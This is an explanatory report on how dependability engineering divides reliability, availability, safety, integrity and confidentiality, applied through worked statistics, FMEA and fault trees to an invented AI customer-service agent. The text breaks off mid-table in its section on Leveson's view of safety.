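# How engineers divide system safety into separate properties, and which divisions carry over to AI agents

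## The basic vocabulary and three meanings of "separate"

Dependability engineering deals with whether people can justifiably rely on a technical system. For a railway signal or a radiation therapy machine, engineers ask separately how often it performs its function (reliability), whether it can injure someone (safety), whether an intruder could misuse it (security) and how fast a technician could repair it (maintainability). Each property usually has its own methods and, in large organisations, often its own department. The names are decades old, but it is less clear how separate the properties themselves are. This matters in practice now that companies hand work to AI agents, meaning language models combined with software that lets them call tools and act over several steps.

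Suppose a travel company runs such an agent for customer service. The agent reads bookings, issues refunds and cancels reservations, and it handles 1,000 requests a day. The company is invented and its numbers are illustrative. The example is useful because a single agent can fail customers in several different ways on the same afternoon.

### System, function and service

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a widely used vocabulary for such failures. It defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, which make up its environment. Somebody has to choose the boundary between the two. An engineer at the travel company might draw it around the language model, the tools and the program that connects them, leaving the customers, the airlines and the bank in the environment. A colleague who works only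 on the model might draw a tighter boundary that puts the tools in the environment too.

The function of a system is what people intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. The service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another system. Service is correct when it implements the function. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

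Avizienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's intended function, not the written description of that function. Suppose the travel company's specification tells the agent to refund any booking that a customer cancels at least seven days before departure, but its writer forgot that sale tickets are non-refundable. An agent that refunds a sale ticket cancelled in time follows the specification exactly but still fails, because the specification did not describe what the company wanted. The fault is in the specification, and the company may discover it only when the accounts do not balance. Avizienis and colleagues accept that, as a result, failures "can be subjective and disputable".

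Two more terms describe what happens before a failure. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong value in memory or a false statement in the text that the language model is working from. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and then it is active.

### One fault, traced to a failure

A programmer at the travel company writes the tool that reads bookings. Airlines send dates with the day first, but the code takes the first number as the month unless it exceeds 12. That line is the fault. The tool reads a departure on 25 July correctly, so the fault stays dormant through weeks of such bookings.

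Then, on 5 July, a customer cancels a flight that leaves three days later, on "08/07". The tool reads the date as 7 August. The fault is now active, and the wrong date is an error, first inside the tool and then in the text the model receives. The error propagates to the model's next output, which treats a full refund as due because the departure appears to be more than seven days away, and the agent prepares a payment of £300. Nobody outside the system could have noticed anything yet. The failure occurs when the payment leaves, because the service delivered is then no longer correct. If the agent reports "refund completed" without warning anyone, the taxonomy classes the failure as unsignalled.

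Whether an event counts as a failure or a fault depends on where we draw the system boundary. The booking tool, taken on its own, failed when it returned the wrong date, and that failure was an external fault for the rest of the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the 2004 terms to the exchange between an agent and a tool server, and divides what can go wrong there into timing failures (the result comes late or never) and content failures (the result comes but is wrong or unusable). The mistaken refund is likewise a failure of the agent and a fault for the company's accounting system.

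Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avizienis and colleagues, whether an error does so depends on the redundancy in the system and on whether the system ever uses the faulty part of its state. A payment tool that checked departure dates itself would have blocked the £300 payment, and a second lookup might by luck have overwritten the wrong date. In an agent, the model can also detect and correct a mistake. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded agent runs on computer and web tasks, and found that the agent recovered from 725 of them (about 52%) without outside help. On web tasks performed with GPT-5, agents recovered from only 66 of 201 errors (about 33%). Recovery here means that the agent cleared the local error, not that it finished the task.

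The words "adjudged or hypothesized" also matter in practice, because an investigator of the £300 refund could blame the line of code, the reviewer who passed it or the ambiguous date format, and each choice suggests a different repair. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest deviation that led to the failure. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of those runs. The model and the annotators chose the same step in 40 runs, while the model chose an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. Some disagreement is expected, because the annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, which may not be the first wrong step. Wang and colleagues also have not measured how far human annotators would agree with the model's records,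 so the counts are better evidence that origins are hard to identify than of where they are. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that weak error handling and limited logging hide the causes of many faults in agent software, which makes origins even harder to find.

Standards differ on what "fault" means. CENELEC (2012), Europe's committee for electrotechnical standards, used the word in a draft of the European railway standard for the state of being unable to perform a required function, which often follows a failure. That nearly reverses the order of the 2004 chain. The international successor, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can lead to an error, which is close to the 2004 sense and to the one used here.

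### The attributes

Avizienis and colleagues use dependability as the umbrella term and define it in two ways. The older definition is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The newer one is a test of whether a system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A system can fail occasionally and still pass this test, but someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable. That threshold can change greatly. The first requirement for the Advanced Automation System, a planned replacement for American air traffic control computers, allowed complete outages of 3 seconds a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes.

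Dependability has five attributes: availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security adds a sixth, confidentiality. The paper defines security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, rather than as another attribute on the list. For security, the system must be available for authorised actions only, and an "improper" alteration means an unauthorised one.

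Industry often works with a shorter list. Railway engineers use RAMS, which stands for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, and IEC sets out a twelve-phase process for specifying and demonstrating all four, from first concept to decommissioning. RAMS does not include integrity or confidentiality. CENELEC stated in its draft that the standard set no requirements for system security. The 2025 international edition no longer lists this among its exclusions, though RAMS still names only four properties. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, has a third list. Its core attributes of dependability are reliability, maintainability, supportability (how well an organisation can support an item's maintenance) and the availability that results from these three.

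| Attribute | Definition in the 2004 taxonomy | In RAMS | In the IEC vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | readiness for correct service | yes | core, as a result of the others |
| Reliability | continuity of correct service | yes | core |
| Maintainability | ability to undergo modifications and repairs | yes | core |
| Safety | absence of catastrophic consequences on the users and the environment | yes | in some cases |
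| Integrity | absence of improper system alterations | no | in some cases |
| Confidentiality | absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | no | not named; security in some cases |

Avizienis and colleagues trace one international definition centred on availability back to the telephone companies, whose main worry was a dead line. Their own list of attributes began among specialists in fault-tolerant computers. In 1980 a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". Its members presented seven position papers in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie published a synthesis in 1985. A 1992 book added security to the attributes and malicious faults to the causes of failure. Later work split security into its three components and included faults that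 people introduce deliberately but without malice, such as leaving out a protection to save money. By 2004 the dependability and security communities had moved closer together, as dependability researchers realised that accidental faults were only part of their problem and security researchers realised that they had focused too much on confidentiality.

Two of the definitions need changes before anyone can apply them to an agent. The definition of reliability as "continuity of correct service" gives no number. Electropedia's *reliability* entry (2015) adds a given time interval and given conditions, so we can state reliability as the probability that a system performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. The 2004 definition of safety covers only catastrophic consequences, but here safety means the absence of unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment,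 whether or not any component failed. The qualification about component failure owes much to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

For the travel company, availability means that the agent answers even when a customer writes at three in the morning. Reliability concerns how many of the day's 1,000 requests end as they should. Safety concerns whether the agent might cancel the hotel room of someone who lands at midnight with a sick child, even at the request of a relative who is entitled to cancel it. Integrity means that booking records change only when they should, and confidentiality means that nobody reads a stranger's itinerary. Maintainability concerns how long the company needs to correct the agent when an airline changes its refund rules, and whether the correction breaks anything else.

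### Three claims in one word

These attributes are not independent of each other. Avizienis and colleagues note that availability conflicts with both safety and confidentiality, and Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* repeats that the attributes "tend to conflict". Both works describe the division by means (preventing, tolerating, removing and forecasting faults) as much more "orthogonal". Wang and colleagues apply the point to agents. Because an agent that stops can preserve safety while leaving its task unfinished, they conclude that the attributes need separate measures. Some attributes may have no usable measure. In 2004, Avizienis and colleagues reported that engineers considered it unfeasible to evaluate safety against accidental development faults, or security against intentional ones, because there was no accepted basis in probability theory for doing so.

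The phrase "separate properties" can therefore mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. This report distinguishes them for the purpose of analysis; the standards and papers above do not sort them this way.

Two properties are *distinct in definition* when a system can have either without the other. Two failures are *statistically independent* when one occurring does not change the probability of the other, so that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). A property is *separately assurable* when engineers can gather evidence for it alone and the evidence still holds after they combine the system's parts.

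Reliability and availability easily pass the first test. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, an agent with one two-hour outage and an agent with 120 one-minute outages both have 99.7% availability, although the first breaks down once in the month and the second four times a day. The two properties are still linked, because availability depends on reliability and maintainability combined, as IEC notes.

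Two properties can be distinct in definition without failing independently. Let A be the event that a request to the travel agent ends in the wrong outcome, and B the event that the agent discloses another customer's booking. A is a failure of reliability and B is a failure of confidentiality. Either can occur without the other, since an agent could settle every request correctly but disclose a booking, or disclose nothing but miscalculate refunds. Suppose each event occurs in 10 of the day's 1,000 requests, so that P(A) = P(B) = 0.01. If the events were independent, both would occur in the same request with probability 0.0001, or about once in ten days.

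Now suppose that the booking tool searches by surname alone, and that on 8 requests a day it returns the booking of another customer with the same surname. The agent settles the request on the wrong booking and gives the customer that booking's details. Eight of the ten wrong outcomes are then also disclosures. The probability of a disclosure given a wrong outcome is 0.8 instead of 0.01, and the two failures happen together eight times a day, eighty times as often as the multiplication predicted. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several things fail together because of one shared cause.

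The test results are also misleading. One team tests refunds and, for convenience, replaces the booking tool with a test version that always returns the right record. It finds 2 wrong outcomes per 1,000 requests. Another team uses the same test version to test for disclosures and also finds 2 per 1,000. Both teams have reported accurately on what they tested. A manager who multiplies their results expects both failures to occur in the same request once in 250 days, but the live agent produces eight such requests in one day. Each team's figure is also too low by a factor of five.

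Separate assurance is also possible without independence. If the second team had tested the complete agent, with the real booking tool and a fair sample of requests, it would have found 10 disclosures per 1,000. That figure would have held in service even though the failures are strongly linked, and only multiplying the failure rates would have given a wrong result.

Two failures can also be independent even though a change meant to prevent one makes the other more common. Suppose the company repairs the search, which leaves 2 wrong outcomes and 2 disclosures per 1,000, with unrelated causes. It then adds a long privacy policy to the model's instructions, which raises wrong outcomes to 6 per 1,000 on every kind of request. The two failures are still independent, but the refund team's earlier test results no longer apply. A test result for one property therefore needs a record of the configuration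 that produced it, even where nobody suspects a shared cause.

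## Reliability as performance of a stated function

A reliability figure that leaves out the function, the time or the conditions is hard to use. If the travel company says its agent is "99% reliable", it might mean that the agent has no outages on 99 days in 100, or that it handles 99 requests in 100 correctly. Checking these claims requires different data, and one could be true while the other is false.

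Most standard reliability calculations are short, but it is harder to know when their assumptions hold, and several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

### Failure rates and repair times

In the simplest case, a running system is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has already run. Its failure rate λ is then constant, and the probability that it runs for a time t without failing is

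R(t) = exp(−λt)

According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, the exponential distribution is the only one with a constant failure rate, λ, and its mean time to fail is 1/λ. Suppose the travel agent's service goes down once every 500 running hours on average, so λ = 0.002 per hour. The probability of a full day without an outage is exp(−0.002 × 24) = 0.953, but for a 30-day month of 720 hours it is 0.24. The 500-hour mean can be misleading because only 37% of running periods last that long, and half end within 347 hours.

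*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) explains why software can have a failure rate even though code does not wear out. A program's faults are there from the start, and its answer for any given input and internal state is either right or wrong, but the environment supplies inputs in an unpredictable order. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, then the probability of t hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(Kt). This is very close to exp(−pKt), which is the exponential formula with λ = pK. If the travel agent gets 1 request in 100 wrong, it has about a 37% chance of handling 100 requests in a row correctly.

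Availability also takes repair into account. In the long run it equals

MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted here as running time only, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. With 500 running hours between outages and two hours to fix each one, the agent's availability is 500/502, or 99.6%.

A system can have high availability and low reliability, or the reverse. Suppose the connection to a payment service drops on average once an hour and comes back after one second. Its availability is 3,600/3,601, or 99.97%, but the probability of an eight-hour shift without a drop is exp(−8), about 0.03%. The drops hardly matter for a search, which the agent can repeat, but they matter a good deal for a refund, because an agent that loses the connection halfway through a payment may send the money twice. A fare database that fails on average once in 8,760 running hours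 (a year) but takes the supplier 30 days to rebuild has the opposite problem. Once running, it has a 99.7% chance of getting through the next day without failing, but its availability is only 92.4%.

The travel company also has to decide what counts as the agent being available. A status page that only checks whether the agent replies will show it as available even if it miscalculates every refund.

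### Steps in series and copies in parallel

Parts are in series when the system works only if all of them work. If the parts fail independently, the probability that all of them work is the product of their separate probabilities:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

An agent that needs twenty steps to settle a rebooking, and gets each step right 99% of the time, has a 0.99²⁰ chance of completing all twenty, or about 82%. To complete the whole task 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. When a system needs all its parts to work and each part has a constant failure rate, the failure rates add, so twenty parts that each last 10,000 hours on average make a system that lasts 500 hours on average.

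Parts are in parallel when the system fails only if all of them fail. Under independence the failure probabilities multiply instead:

1 − R = (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

Two booking lookups that each succeed 99% of the time, where either is enough, fail together once in 10,000 requests.

When parts tend to fail together, the series formula underestimates reliability and the parallel formula overestimates it. Suppose that all the failures fall on the same 1% of requests, perhaps those with badly scanned passports. The twenty-step task then succeeds 99% of the time instead of 82%, and the two lookups fail together once in 100 requests instead of once in 10,000. Engineers therefore tend to worry more about correlated failures in backup systems.

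The series formula also assumes that a single failed step ruins the task. But agents often recover, as they did from about half of the errors that Duan and colleagues collected. If the travel agent corrects half of the 1% of steps it gets wrong, the twenty-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. A step's reliability should therefore be the probability that it leaves no lasting error, which is harder to measure than whether the step was right.

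*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests how success declines as tasks get longer, using 10,664 recorded agent runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve, in which the same fraction of the remaining runs fails at each added step, fitted better than a straight line or a threshold. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some critical length. For those combinations, engineers could not predict the drop from a success rate measured on short tasks.

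### Listing what can fail

To use the formulas, engineers need a list of things that can go wrong, and they often draw one up with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through the system part by part and write down the ways each part could fail (its failure modes), what might cause each failure, and how it would affect the rest of the system and its users. They also record how someone would notice the failure and what would prevent it or limit the damage. They then rank the failure modes, usually by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and work on the highest-ranked ones. When the design changes, they revisit the affected entries.

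*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts this worksheet to AI. It assigns each failure mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the agent's operating loop, its conduct, and the wider network and its governance. A wrong prediction is a failure of a technical component, retrying without limit is a failure of the operating loop, and acting outside the agent's authority is a failure of conduct. Some rows have no obvious counterpart in hardware, such as "zombie memory", where an agent keeps reusing outdated stored information.

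Part of a worksheet for the travel company might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Sign of trouble | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking tool | returns the wrong departure date | ambiguous date format | agent offers a refund that is not due | dates differ from the airline's record | one fixed date format |
| Language model | proposes a refund on a sale ticket | fare rules missing from its instructions | company loses money if the check misses it | refund rate rises for one fare type | fare rules supplied with each booking |
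| Refund check | approves a wrong proposal | check reads the same wrong data as the agent | wrong refund leaves the company | accounts do not balance | separate lookup at the airline |
| Payment service | pays one refund twice | retry after a lost connection | customer receives double | two payments with one booking number | unique reference for each refund |

FMEA mostly analyzes failures one at a time, so it covers individual parts thoroughly but handles combinations of failures poorly. For example, the failure in the second row harms the company only if the failure in the third row also happens.

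### A fault tree for a wrong refund

Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used it in 1962 to analyse the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Boeing improved the technique, and a large study of nuclear reactor safety later extended it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos and Vesely, 2002) describes how analysts specify an undesired state of the system, called the top event, and then look for all the realistic ways it could come about. Lecture slides from HPI (2013), a German computing institute, repeat the handbook's reason for starting from failure, which is that complete failure is usually easy to define, while success comes in degrees and is hard to pin down.

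For the travel company, the top event is "wrong refund paid", counted per request. The analyst also sets the boundary of the analysis, which here includes the agent, the automatic check on its proposals and the payment service, but excludes dishonest staff and bank errors.

The next step is to ask what could directly cause the top event and to join the causes with gates. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, the output of an OR gate occurs if any one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. A wrong refund leaves the company if a wrong proposal gets past the check, or if the payment service duplicates a correct one. For a wrong proposal to get through, the agent has to make it and the check has to miss it. The analyst stops at events for which the company has data, which are the basic events of the tree:

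- Wrong refund paid (OR)
  - Wrong proposal gets through (AND)
    - Agent proposes a wrong refund: 0.01
    - Check misses it: 0.05
  - Payment service duplicates a refund: 0.00001

The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. In this tree, one is the pair "agent proposes" and "check misses", and the other is the duplicate payment alone. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, so on the drawing the payment service looks like the weak spot.

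The AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The exact formula for the OR gate is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)(1 − 0.00001), but with probabilities this small, adding them gives practically the same answer, 0.00051. At 1,000 requests a day, the company pays a wrong refund about once every two days. Duplicate payments account for only 2% of these, so eliminating them would barely change the total. A check that missed half as many errors would nearly halve it.

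Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is valid only if the check's failures are independent of the agent's errors. The 0.05 must be the check's failure rate on the wrong refunds the agent actually proposes, and testing the check on made-up errors measures a different rate. If the check relies on the same misread date as the agent, it will approve almost every mistake of that kind.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the Fréchet bounds to limit the probability that two failures occur together when nobody knows how they depend on each other. If the failures have probabilities a and b, the joint probability lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Here that range is 0 to 0.01, so the company might pay a wrong refund once in a hundred days or ten times a day. It can narrow the range by collecting the agent's wrong proposals and measuring what fraction the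 check lets through. Multiplying the agent's error rate of 0.01 by that fraction gives the joint probability, whether or not the failures are independent. For systems of several agents, where copies of the same model tend to fail together, Pan and colleagues similarly advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of conditional independence.

### What a clean test can establish

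Suppose the company tests the whole system instead and finds no wrong refunds. The failure probability may still be above zero, but the result limits how large it can plausibly be. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. *R-BED* uses the exact formula and gives 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for bounds of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. To claim no more than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 requests, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs, which is a month of its traffic.

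The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a system that passes is good enough. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 will almost always fail the test, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 74% chance of passing. To have a good chance of passing, a company therefore needs a system whose failure rate is several times lower than the one it wants to demonstrate.

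If one failure occurs, the requirement rises from about 30,000 runs to about 47,000, with no further failures. If the company then corrects the fault that caused it, the result is a new version, and the strict count starts again from zero.

All of this also depends on someone recognising a failure. A wrong refund that nobody notices goes into the record as a clean run.

### Butler and Finelli's limit

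Demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 by testing is tedious but possible. Aircraft and nuclear plants need far smaller probabilities, and in 1991 Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that nobody could demonstrate them by experiment. They considered three ways to show that a system met requirements of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours.

The most direct way to measure reliability is to run the system and wait for it to fail. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy on test would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once, and ten thousand copies running at the same time would take 114 years. A single failure is still weak evidence. A test with tolerable error rates would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with the same number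 of copies.

Engineers can also repair a program as they test it and use a reliability growth model to estimate the latest version's failure rate from the improvement between earlier versions. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to published data on a program whose first version failed on 98% of inputs and whose sixth failed on 0.08%. They assumed that the program processes one input a minute and, in the method's favour, that the trend would continue. The programmers would then have to remove about 17 bugs to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Finding the last bug alone would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. For the other five programs in the data, the same calculation gave between 19 and 66 years.

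Redundancy is the most tempting of the three because engineers only have to measure failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ to calculate a much lower one, but the calculation assumes that failures are independent. Three teams write the program separately and the system takes a majority vote, so it fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails independently with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per execution, the system fails with a probability of about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from 0 to about 10⁻².

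Engineers therefore have to show that the versions seldom fail together. Butler and Finelli point out that the probability of two versions failing together adds directly to the system's failure probability, without being multiplied by any other small number. It must therefore be ultra-low too, and measuring it is as hard as the original problem. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, and two of them fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate the rate of joint failures at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is about a thousand times too low.

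The argument concerns what people can demonstrate statistically. A program may well be that reliable, and a mathematical proof may give good reason to believe it. But Butler and Finelli hold that no experiment can show whether formal verification or redundancy is better in this range, because comparing them would require the same impossible tests.

Butler and Finelli's figures for black-box testing depend on the cost of copies. They assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten, since fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive. Software in a data centre is much cheaper to copy, and with a million copies the wait for a first failure shrinks to about 14 months. The difficulty is then to supply billions of hours of realistic and varied inputs and to judge whether each output is right, a problem Butler and Finelli also mention. A flight simulator can provide many of the inputs and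 judgements needed to test an autopilot. For an agent that answers customers in ordinary language, judging the answers is often most of the work of testing.

### Stating a reliability claim for an agent

Pan and colleagues argue that the established methods carry over to AI systems if engineers reinterpret some of the terms. They say a reliability claim needs a failure definition, an operating envelope (the inputs, tools, users and conditions for which the claim is made) and evidence. The travel company might write, "In English-language requests about single bookings, with the current model, instructions and tools, the agent pays a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, as shown by 30,000 clean runs in September." If the company adds group bookings, the agent is operating outside the envelope, and the September runs no longer support the claim.

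Pan and colleagues define failure broadly, including unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning counts as a reasoning failure. Under Avizienis and colleagues' definitions, that would be an error, because users still received correct service. Counting such cases could give early warning, but the count is hard to trust because, as Pan and colleagues caution, a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That is sensible for a doubtful refund, but an agent that handed every request to a person would get a perfect score on this measure alone, so the company also needs to report how many requests the agent completes.

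A rate needs a denominator, which reliability engineers call exposure. For cars it is usually miles, and for agents Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls. They show why exposure matters by counting how many times self-driving cars left autonomous mode in Californian road tests from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had the highest total, 224, and Zoox had 58. But Zoox had 0.593 per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's 0.083.

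The choice of unit also affects whether a change looks like an improvement. Suppose the travel agent makes five tool calls per request and gets 10 requests in 1,000 wrong, which is 2 failures per 1,000 calls. After an update, it makes ten calls per request and still gets 10 requests in 1,000 wrong. The failure rate per call has halved, although customers get wrong results as often as before.

Engineers have long compared a machine's failures before and after a repair, and Pan and colleagues propose the same comparison for each version of an AI system. They count model updates, revised instructions and tighter permissions as repairs. The analogy is imperfect because replacing a worn bearing seldom changes how the brakes behave, whereas a new model can change the agent's behaviour on every kind of request. Pan and colleagues therefore treat earlier evidence as out of date when the model, the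 tools or the documents that the system consults change. If the company's supplier updates the model every three weeks, a test that needs 30 days of live traffic will never finish, so the company will have to run it on recorded or simulated requests.

So far this is mainly a plan for future work. The worked cases come from self-driving cars and image recognition, and Pan and colleagues found no field data that record both agents' failures and their exposure. They note that most of the agent studies they draw on are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers introduced.

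### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed applying the exponential formula to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. One rationale, in the Forethought edition, is that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the risk per human-minute is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes 90% of half-hour tasks should complete 81% of one-hour tasks.

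The data came from METR, a research organisation that estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than this. A constant failure rate would make it about three times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis that the rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter k equals 1 for a constant failure rate and is smaller for a falling one. k was below 1 for every model, and mostly near 0.6. Agents that survive the early part of a task seemed to become less likely to fail.

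*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 0.1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 10% risk. At the first step, the average risk is about 5%. By the twenty-first, most of the hard tasks have failed and the remaining tasks are mainly easy, so the average risk is about 1.2%, even though no individual task has become safer.

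Repeated runs of the same task can partly separate the two explanations, because they show how much of the variation lies between tasks. Using METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model from the repeated runs. In the older of two data releases, the runs gave evidence of a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer release, that evidence depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for each of the ten strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. These results also require assumptions that the data cannot verify, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer.

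The travel company therefore has no good basis for extrapolating from short requests to long ones, particularly at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

### Whether test runs are independent trials

The 3/n bound does not depend on the failure rate within a task, but it does require independent runs drawn from the distribution that the agent will meet in service. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's repeated runs of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If runs were independent given how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. They call the independence assumption "certainly wrong".

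Much of that agreement may mean that a given system can do some tasks and cannot do others of the same length. Zhao looked for extra agreement between runs launched in the same batch, which would suggest shared technical conditions, and found none when pooling all models. But the check was weak, because in simulations with a modest real correlation, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time.

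Reusing test cases would give the travel company less evidence than the same number of separate requests would. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats repeated attempts at one problem as a cluster, in which n attempts count as only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts. If the company tries 3,000 requests ten times each and ρ is 0.5, its 30,000 runs count as about 5,500 independent ones. If none fail, the company can claim a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,800, instead of 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 1,800 figure is only a rough guide, because the correction was designed for averages and not for zero-failure bounds. Repeating requests is still useful for measuring consistency, one of the properties into which researchers at Princeton divide agent reliability.

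Drawing 30,000 different requests at random from real traffic solves most of this problem. The requests can vary in difficulty because each run is still a fresh draw from the same mixture of requests.

The mixture of requests can change after the test, even if the test sampled them randomly. An airline strike can double the share of cancellations overnight, and every fare change alters which refunds are correct. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability per input and observed that if it changed, even more testing would be needed, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time. Customers can also change the mixture deliberately. A customer who discovers a wording that produces an undeserved refund can send it again every day, and last month's requests may contain no example of it.

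## Safety as avoidance of harm, with or without failure

The travel company's 30,000 clean runs would be good evidence that its agent rarely pays a wrong refund, but much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because the testers counted a run as clean whenever the refund was right. They would have counted a run as clean even if the agent correctly refunded a hotel room and left a traveller with nowhere to sleep.

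Leveson (2011) writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She is rejecting engineers' assumption that a sufficiently reliable system will also be safe, which she calls one of the most pervasive in the field. Her claim is influential, but part of it depends on how she uses the word "failure".

### Leveson's argument

The definition of reliability makes failure relative to a component's requirements and operating conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, we do not say that the brakes failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. If a component has no specified or assumed requirements, nothing it does can count as a failure.

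Leveson instead defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is any event that causes a loss that nobody planned and that people find unacceptable. She leaves requirements out of the definition, so a loss counts against safety even if no one had written a rule against it.

Components that all meet their requirements can still cause a loss together, so reliable components are not enough for safety. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Her best-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Investigators attributed the crash to spurious signals that the landing legs produced as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this noise and considered it normal, but the software requirements treated such a signal as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. The legs and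 the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how one would affect the other.

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes a similar accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. For any fault in the plant, the computer was supposed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve released the contents into the atmosphere.

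The gearbox's low oil level had no physical effect on the reactor, even if it counts as a fault. If the computer had ignored the signal, the flow of cooling water would have kept increasing. A more reliable computer would still have frozen the controls. Leveson points out that engineers who had foreseen this sequence of events would have changed the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve, rather than estimating the sequence's probability.

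High reliability is also not necessary for safety. A fail-safe system goes into a safe state when something breaks. A railway signal that turns red whenever it loses power, and loses power every week, is very unreliable, but the trains stop instead of colliding. People can also be unreliable and safe. Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the situation, and that operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, contributed to an accident by following their training.

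The lander's components met their requirements, but the lander itself failed to land. This case therefore shows that reliable components can make up an unsafe system, but not that a reliable system can be unsafe. For that stronger conclusion, Leveson uses the example of a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surroundings.

| Case | Did the components meet their requirements? | Did the whole system do its job? | Harm |
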